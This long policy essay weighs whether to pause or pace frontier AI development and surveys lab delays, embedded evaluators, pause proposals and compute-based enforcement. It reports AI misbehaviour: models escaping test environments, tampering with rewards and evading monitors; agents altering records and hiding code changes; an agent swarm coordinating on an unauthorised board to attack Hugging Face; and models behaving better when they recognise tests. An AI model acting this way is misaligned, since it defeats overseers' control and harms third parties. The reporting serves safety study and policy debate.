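The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are or how severe the test failures were. But the companies' replies are consistent with the general picture. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its staff already use unreleased models for research, including the one behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so alignment and security matter before any customer gets access.

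On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The explanation, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment before it began. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

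A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether this is a real pause, since a company that has just finished pretraining one model might spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule that out, but the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). That sets the company back in a close race. Smaller research projects have continued, and Amodei expects them to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

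A company may keep a model in-house for reasons other than safety. Because chips are scarce, it may prefer to reserve a model that is expensive to run for its own research. The number of unreleased models therefore overstates how many are withheld for safety reasons.

### Training tasks that outran their reviewers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. A badly built environment may reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag.

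In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including tasks that rewarded cheating and tasks that didn't work. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic also tested what happens without such checks by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. No publicly available model that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as much. A normal training run contains a much smaller share of bad environments, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

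Much of this shortage is a lack of staff and tools. If a company doubles its output of environments and a tenth of them still need human judgement, it needs twice as many reviewers or more accurate monitors. Problems found early are also much easier to fix. In February, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating while training Mythos Preview and had to undo only three days of work.

Later in the year, both companies had to pause some training. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after incidents of its own, and had resumed most of them under closer monitoring by the end of August.

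### What a test can rule out

A developer can run many tests, but their value depends on how closely they match real use. If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Passing three million tests would therefore rule out a rate above one in a million at that confidence level. At a rate of one in a million, a model that performs 100 million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day.

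A frontier company can afford millions of automated runs. The harder problem is that the formula assumes a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, extra runs add little information about how it behaves in use.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. In simulated scenarios, the models worked as research assistants at a frontier laboratory. The researchers also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment.

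Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, when the company's own staff are using the model. These risks also depend on facts about the company that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

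Models can also do well on old tests but fail in new ways. Anthropic reports substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but its newer case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Developers can measure such failures only after they think to look for them.

### Buying better security

Extra money and staff help more with security. In early April Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the reassigned teams had met their targets by early summer.

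The work included cutting the number of accounts with access to the weights and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. During the winter delay, Anthropic plans to add highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and replace some outside software with its own. These changes are slow and expensive, but security engineers know how to make them.

It is less clear how much security would be enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the likely attackers, and a company may not learn until much later that a state has copied its weights. More capable models are also more attractive to steal, so each generation needs stronger protection.

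### Six people for four months

Outside evaluators used to work mostly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, relied partly on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages missing from the report's public version. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

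OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

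These teams are small. Apollo's six people will do 24 person-months of work in total, which the 100 or more employees Anthropic moved to safety work could do in about a week.

Assessors' access is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

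Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms under which Apollo can publish. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful but leave OpenAI considerable control over the evidence readers see.

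Money is probably not the main shortage. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, or half a percent of the rate at which it was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

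Experienced people are harder to find because evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Many people who know how frontier models are trained learned it while working for the companies that build them, and often received shares as part of their pay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-qualified evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

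Governments have the same hiring problem and usually less money. Britain started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a twentieth of what Anthropic now expects to spend on evaluation capacity each year. Current budgets may be larger.

Some developers also give governments more access than others. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the British institute could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A model's reasoning can show whether it recognised a test, so the evidence behind the GPT-5 results was weaker.

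### Can AI do the missing safety work?

AI can already do some of the work of checking and securing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

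As the title indicates, people had already characterised these failures well. The agents were working to improve a score, which is the kind of research AI does best. The result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has described, or about models as capable as those the companies are holding back. Models have also done little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals.

A good test score can mislead an automated researcher. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training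 on stories about AIs behaving well. An agent told only to raise the test score might have settled on the first method, so people still need to design independent checks.

Even the better methods may not generalize far enough. In December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

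Delegating more safety research to models also requires some trust in them, which is why Souly and colleagues tested for sabotage. AI can safely take on more of the work that people can check easily, such as finding security flaws or screening training environments. Judging whether a new model is safe is harder to delegate, because an error might not appear until after release.

### Laws and model generations

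Legislation takes much longer than any of this work. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at leading AI companies in only four years. Congress can take several years to act on a problem. The European Union's AI Act took just over four years to go from the first proposal to the start of its rules for general-purpose models.

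| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's new wait before using a frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Transluce's assessment at OpenAI | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5 | About 2 months |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to rules for general-purpose models | 4 years and 3 months |

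At the pace of 2026, a developer could update its best public model about ten times in the time it takes to develop a law like the EU's. Evaluators have a similar problem over shorter periods. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than either assessment in the table, and by the time a four-month study ends, the company may be about to replace the model.

Slow legislation has some advantages. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless tests and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. It now wants binding tests carried out by a government agency or approved private organisations.

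An agency that can update its own standards could respond faster than a legislature, and some bills before Congress would create one. It would still need staff who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one. If it relied on private evaluators, it would have to compete with the companies for many of the same people.

### Are the delays temporary?

Amodei treats safety largely as a matter of good choices and careful work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers and governments can make the risks very small, though never zero. Several of Anthropic's delays fit this view because they ended within months. The company rebuilt its review of training environments in about a month, and it released a model of the Mythos class about two months after restricting the first one. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also held back the first version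 of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that the same approach will work for superintelligence. Christiano, whose position lies between the two, thinks better graders and fewer opportunities to cheat should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the period of rapid progress.

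The engineering view is convincing for weight security and for vetting training tasks, where companies know what to do and have recently done a lot of it. It is much less convincing for alignment and evaluation, where more engineers would help only if someone first found a method that worked outside the tests, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

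## Should frontier development be paused or slowed?

Slowing frontier development by about a year is probably worthwhile, provided developers spend the year on security, evaluation and alignment. A much longer pause is harder to judge because its value depends on how fast that work would reduce the danger, which nobody has measured.

A pause only postpones the danger unless something scarcer than capability can catch up in the meantime. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three requirements for building advanced AI safely. Developers must know how to make more capable systems safe, they must be able to measure the danger, and someone must be able to hold development back when safety work or measurement falls behind.

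### Stopping, pausing and pacing

A stop has no planned end, while a pause ends on a fixed date or once developers meet some condition. Pacing lets training continue, but slowly enough for safeguards to keep up.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals for a pause foresee an end to it, but that it remains unclear what should trigger that end. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant thinking. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Neither condition comes with a test, so governments could easily disagree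 about whether both had been met.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The same institute's open letter of March 2023, the best-known early call for a pause, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

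That argument works better for alignment research than for the other scarce inputs. Governments could have begun hiring evaluators and drafting laws in 2023 without waiting for better models, although they did not need a pause for that either.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and around 700 joined the attack, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). The damage was small, but in September Amodei worried that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

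A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of frontier companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so each one needs a way to verify that the others are slowing too (*AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter).

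OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman had also begun to talk about giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026).

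### The case for stopping now

Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that, unless companies slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them significantly. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

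Christiano wants laboratories to halt algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Without that protection, stopping later might achieve little, because China could already have stolen the weights.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a longer halt. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI helping on safety research. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of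 years unless companies slow down substantially.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used to favour narrow technical rules. He says companies blocked them for years, so he now wants "a more blunt intervention" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Under his plan, companies would stop their biggest training runs but could still sell access to existing models. They would use the time to make models more reliable, close security holes and help patch critical infrastructure. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, would be exempt.

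Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. He argues that companies should not keep building more capable systems when they have just lost control of their current ones.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
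| Sanders | Advanced AI development | No stated end, and never for superintelligence |
| Hendrycks | The biggest training runs | Indefinitely |
| Christiano | Algorithmic progress | Weights and research secrets are secure |
| Lifland | AI research and development | Developers can build dangerous systems safely, or talks with China fail |
| Amodei | Growth in capability, without a halt | Safeguards have caught up |

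Amodei agrees more with these critics than with Anthropic's competitors of a few years ago, but he rejects a full stop. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

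### Pause to do what?

Dwarkesh Patel asked Sanders this question after Sanders had quoted him in support of a pause. Patel thinks pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, partly because computing power would keep accumulating. He would support a pause to make sure the systems about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, aligned, and capable of aligning their successors.

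This view rests on the claim that safety research needs stronger models. In an online discussion, Davidson estimated that a pause would plausibly be ten times as useful once AI could help greatly with safety problems, and he preferred an international pause in two years to one now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly expects safety progress to be fastest in the weeks and months after a fully capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and being prepared to slow down before full deployment.

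Christiano has a good answer to Patel's question, since protecting weights doesn't require a stronger model. The evidence is mixed on whether alignment research does. Current agents can already reduce known failures, but they choose between research proposals little better than chance, so a more capable model might help a great deal.

Waiting has its own risks, which Gan (2026) tries to measure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually all thinking tasks. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan puts the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during that period at 75% if development continues at full speed. In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 15% if the freed research compute goes to safety.

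Gan then tests whether a later pause would be better. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless by the end. The best time to pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. An ordinary pause that starts after about 16 months does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge.

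This supports pausing before the last, fastest stage, but not necessarily today. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so the period Gan describes has not begun. The case for waiting would also be stronger if productivity rose tenfold, as Davidson suggests, rather than threefold, as Gan tested.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse a later one that would do more good. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. He gives a 10–20% chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years, while Kokotajlo, who debates him, thinks it more likely than not. But Davidson concedes that arguing over the perfect moment could make any pause less likely.

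### Delayed cures and lost investment

About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could eventually prevent most of those deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay.

A pause would delay medicine less if something other than AI capability is holding it back. Postponing a company's next model doesn't delay a drug already in clinical trials, and researchers can keep using the models they have, but a treatment that nobody has found yet could be delayed by the full year. Hendrycks adds that frontier companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none, because their revenue comes from coding. That is a fair criticism of using medicine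 to justify the race, although outside scientists also benefit from general-purpose models.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose. One plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even if safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. Under that plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another plan meets the same monthly limit on risk, and customers would lose about 4% over five years.

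Some opponents of a pause fear that development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period with little funding. In that case, humanity might never get superintelligence or its benefits.

A short pause need not have that effect. Companies could still earn money from existing models, and the world's stock of chips would keep growing even if annual investment stopped rising. An indefinite pause would reduce investment much more, since few people would pay for a cluster that no developer was allowed to train on. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) doubts that a society would forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to a burning person refusing water for fear of never getting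 warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

### Who would get ahead?

If one developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. White reports that after Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

Most advocates of a pause want the US and China to stop training at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* complains that opponents keep treating this proposal as unilateral. It acknowledges the better objection that China might refuse, or agree and cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can still serve a country's own interests. If a government expects uncontrolled superintelligence to harm it more than winning the race would benefit it, it has a reason to stop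 as long as its rivals do too. This depends on what governments believe, so evidence about the danger could matter more than appeals to the common good.

A leading country can also delay development somewhat on its own without falling behind. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stood still. The extra year or two Amodei hopes for would use up that lead, and the many years in Lifland's plan would far exceed it. Both plans therefore need China's cooperation, though Amodei's depends on it less.

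Individual companies face the same problem. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a pause by one company that ends if the others don't follow. The company would move its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. This is easier to arrange than it sounds, because the company can use its own definitions and start without waiting for an agreement. But if its rivals carry on, it will have given up some of its lead and gained only what its staff achieved during the pause.

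### Surveillance, permanence and regulatory capture

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied to Hendrycks that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose doubts that the world could establish an effective global pause, and would oppose one even if it could, because the means of enforcing it might make permanent global tyranny more likely.

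The objection is weaker for a short pause on the largest training runs, because only a few companies have enough chips for them. It becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts, because if algorithms keep improving, smaller clusters can train dangerous models and governments would have to watch many more people. Christiano's proposal avoids some of this by stopping algorithmic progress, but a new algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre.

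David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He means that large companies want rules that protect them from competition. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports independent evaluators but insists that a handful of companies must not control AI.

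However, commercial interest does not explain the wider movement well. Sanders and Hendrycks want to stop the leading companies, and Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A law could also exempt developers too small to build frontier models. Whether a rule shuts out competitors depends on whom it covers and what it costs them, regardless of its supporters' motives.

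### What is a year's delay worth?

The trade-off is between a lower risk of disaster and later benefits. In a simple comparison of the two, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. He also assumes that if it fails, everyone dies at once. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the risk of failure is below 97%.

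Waiting is a third choice, and usually a better one. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die during a year's delay. If p₀ is the risk of launching now and p₁ is the risk a year later, waiting gives people more years of life on average when

0.99 + 0.975 × 1,400 × (1 − p₁) > 1,400 × (1 − p₀)

The 0.99 is the average time lived during the year itself. At a risk of 10%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points.

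In Gan's scenario, safety research at its usual share of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger each month, which lowers a 75% risk to 40% in a year. The next table applies that rate, and half that rate, to lower starting risks. For comparison, Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%, and a group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

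| Risk without a delay | Fall needed to justify a year | Fall at Gan's rate | Fall at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 6.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 12.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 27.5 points | 15.4 points |

A year's delay is worth it in every case except the one with the lowest risk and the slower research. But the rate of 8.3% a month is the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a safety regime could achieve, not a measurement. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would lead to more deaths without reducing the risk.

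Bostrom also derives the best length of delay. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is below one, the formula recommends launching at once. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, it gives these delays:

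| Risk now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and usually pointless if it is very slow. Delays of a decade make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. Lifland's view of the risk is close to this, so his call for many years of slowdown can be reasonable even if we give great weight to the people who would die during the delay.

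The formula treats safety progress as steady, but in practice developers would learn as they went. Bostrom's more detailed models therefore replace the fixed launch date with a rule that developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it fails them. The rule depends on the quality of the tests and on someone being willing to act on a bad result.

### Whose interests count?

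Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on whose interests are counted. For a one-year delay, the key factor is each person's chance of dying that year. A healthy 20-year-old's chance is well under 0.1%, so almost any reduction in AI risk makes waiting worthwhile. For someone with a 10% chance of dying that year, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts a 10% AI risk almost to zero. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

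Whether delay is justified also depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, a year's delay would need to cut a 10% risk by just 0.6 percentage points to be justified.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. Including them makes waiting far more attractive, because extinction would destroy their whole future while a delay would take away very little of it. Suppose we care only about humanity's survival, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk of extinction from AI by just 0.09 percentage points.

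Even then, the ideal risk is not zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, because waiting leaves it exposed to other dangers. It also suggests that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. The people deciding when to launch may therefore want to launch earlier than is best for everyone else.

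The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's approach in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that it leaves out future generations, and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and calculating average life expectancy is no substitute for it.

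A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* says Bostrom's paper has "close to zero relevance for policy" and expects people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that the interests of existing people deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" of ethical views. The paper also says that it does not support any particular policy by itself. Its 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice most pause advocates are offering.

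### How much time would pacing buy?

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the measures he has proposed so far might gain much less. One of them is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the wait stayed in force throughout the period.

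Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to one model, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and all these figures have wide margins of error.

Two months would be of some use. Anthropic needed about that long to build the safeguards for its first generally available model of the Mythos class, and at Gan's rate, two months would remove about 16% of the later danger. It would be long enough to start Christiano's security work, but far too short for alignment research that might take years.

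## What would a pause act on, and could it be enforced?

A pause would have to act mainly on computing power, because governments can count chips and find large data centres, while data, algorithms and ideas are hard to track. The American government could probably enforce a short halt on its own frontier companies now. A pause that also bound China would need a reliable count of the world's AI chips, and would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

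### Which inputs can a government count?

Very few companies handle advanced chips, from the makers of memory and wafers to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Large data centres are visible in satellite images and in the local utility's records, but their power use is weak evidence of what the chips inside are doing.

The other inputs are much harder to control. Datasets are easy to copy, and a new training method may fit on a few pages. Most proven frontier researchers work for a handful of companies, so a government could identify them, but policing what they think about would be far more intrusive than inspecting a building. Finished models are easy to copy too, so rules work best before or during training.

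Each of the main proposals counts something different:

| Rule | What is counted | Who could count it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Operations used to build a model | Auditors with access to company records | Gains from better algorithms |
| Limit on AI doing AI research | Compute for research, or the age of the models doing it | Auditors inside the company | Research by people and permitted models |
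| Approval before release | Results of safety tests | A regulator or approved testers | Models that a company only uses itself |
| Limit on new chips | Chips leaving the factory | Chipmakers and customs officers | Chips already installed |

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already use training-compute thresholds, of 1e25 and 1e26 operations respectively, to determine which models carry extra duties. A cap would turn such a threshold into a limit, but a fixed cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 1e26 operations will achieve after two years what would have taken 9e26 at the start. To keep capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

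Limits on AI research are newer. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. Any capability work they did there would then help their rivals, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research.

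That would leave 5% for everything else. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so its unpublished research would shrink to about a tenth of its size. But if the company's total compute grew 2.6 times a year, the remaining 5% would match the original research compute after about two years and five months. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the percentages.

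Their alternative is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Auditors would then need to tell AI research from ordinary programming, which is hard when the same agent does both.

Approval before release is the most familiar rule, but a model can speed up research or escape its developer's control without ever being released. Rules that cover internal use would close this gap. Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

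A limit on new chips is easy to check at the factory but slow to take effect. If the largest training run uses only 2.5% of installed computing power, as Epoch AI estimated, it could in principle grow fortyfold without new chips.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to regulate risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. However, the risk assessments would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could easily misuse them. The 1% limit is also loose, since it compounds to about 11% over a year.

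For an immediate halt, they suggest a much simpler rule that companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The companies would keep earning money, and auditors would only have to check that no research was running.

### How big would the jump be when a pause ended?

If a pause stops training but people keep making chips and inventing algorithms, the chips and algorithms accumulate, which researchers call a compute overhang. The danger is that the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it, with no intermediate models for people to learn from.

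Suppose usable compute grows 2.6-fold a year, about the recent rate, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. After a two-year halt, a developer could use about 61 times (2.6² × 3²) the effective compute of its last run.

| What continues during the two years | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 6.8 times | 9 times | 61 times |
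| Algorithms only | No change | 9 times | 9 times |
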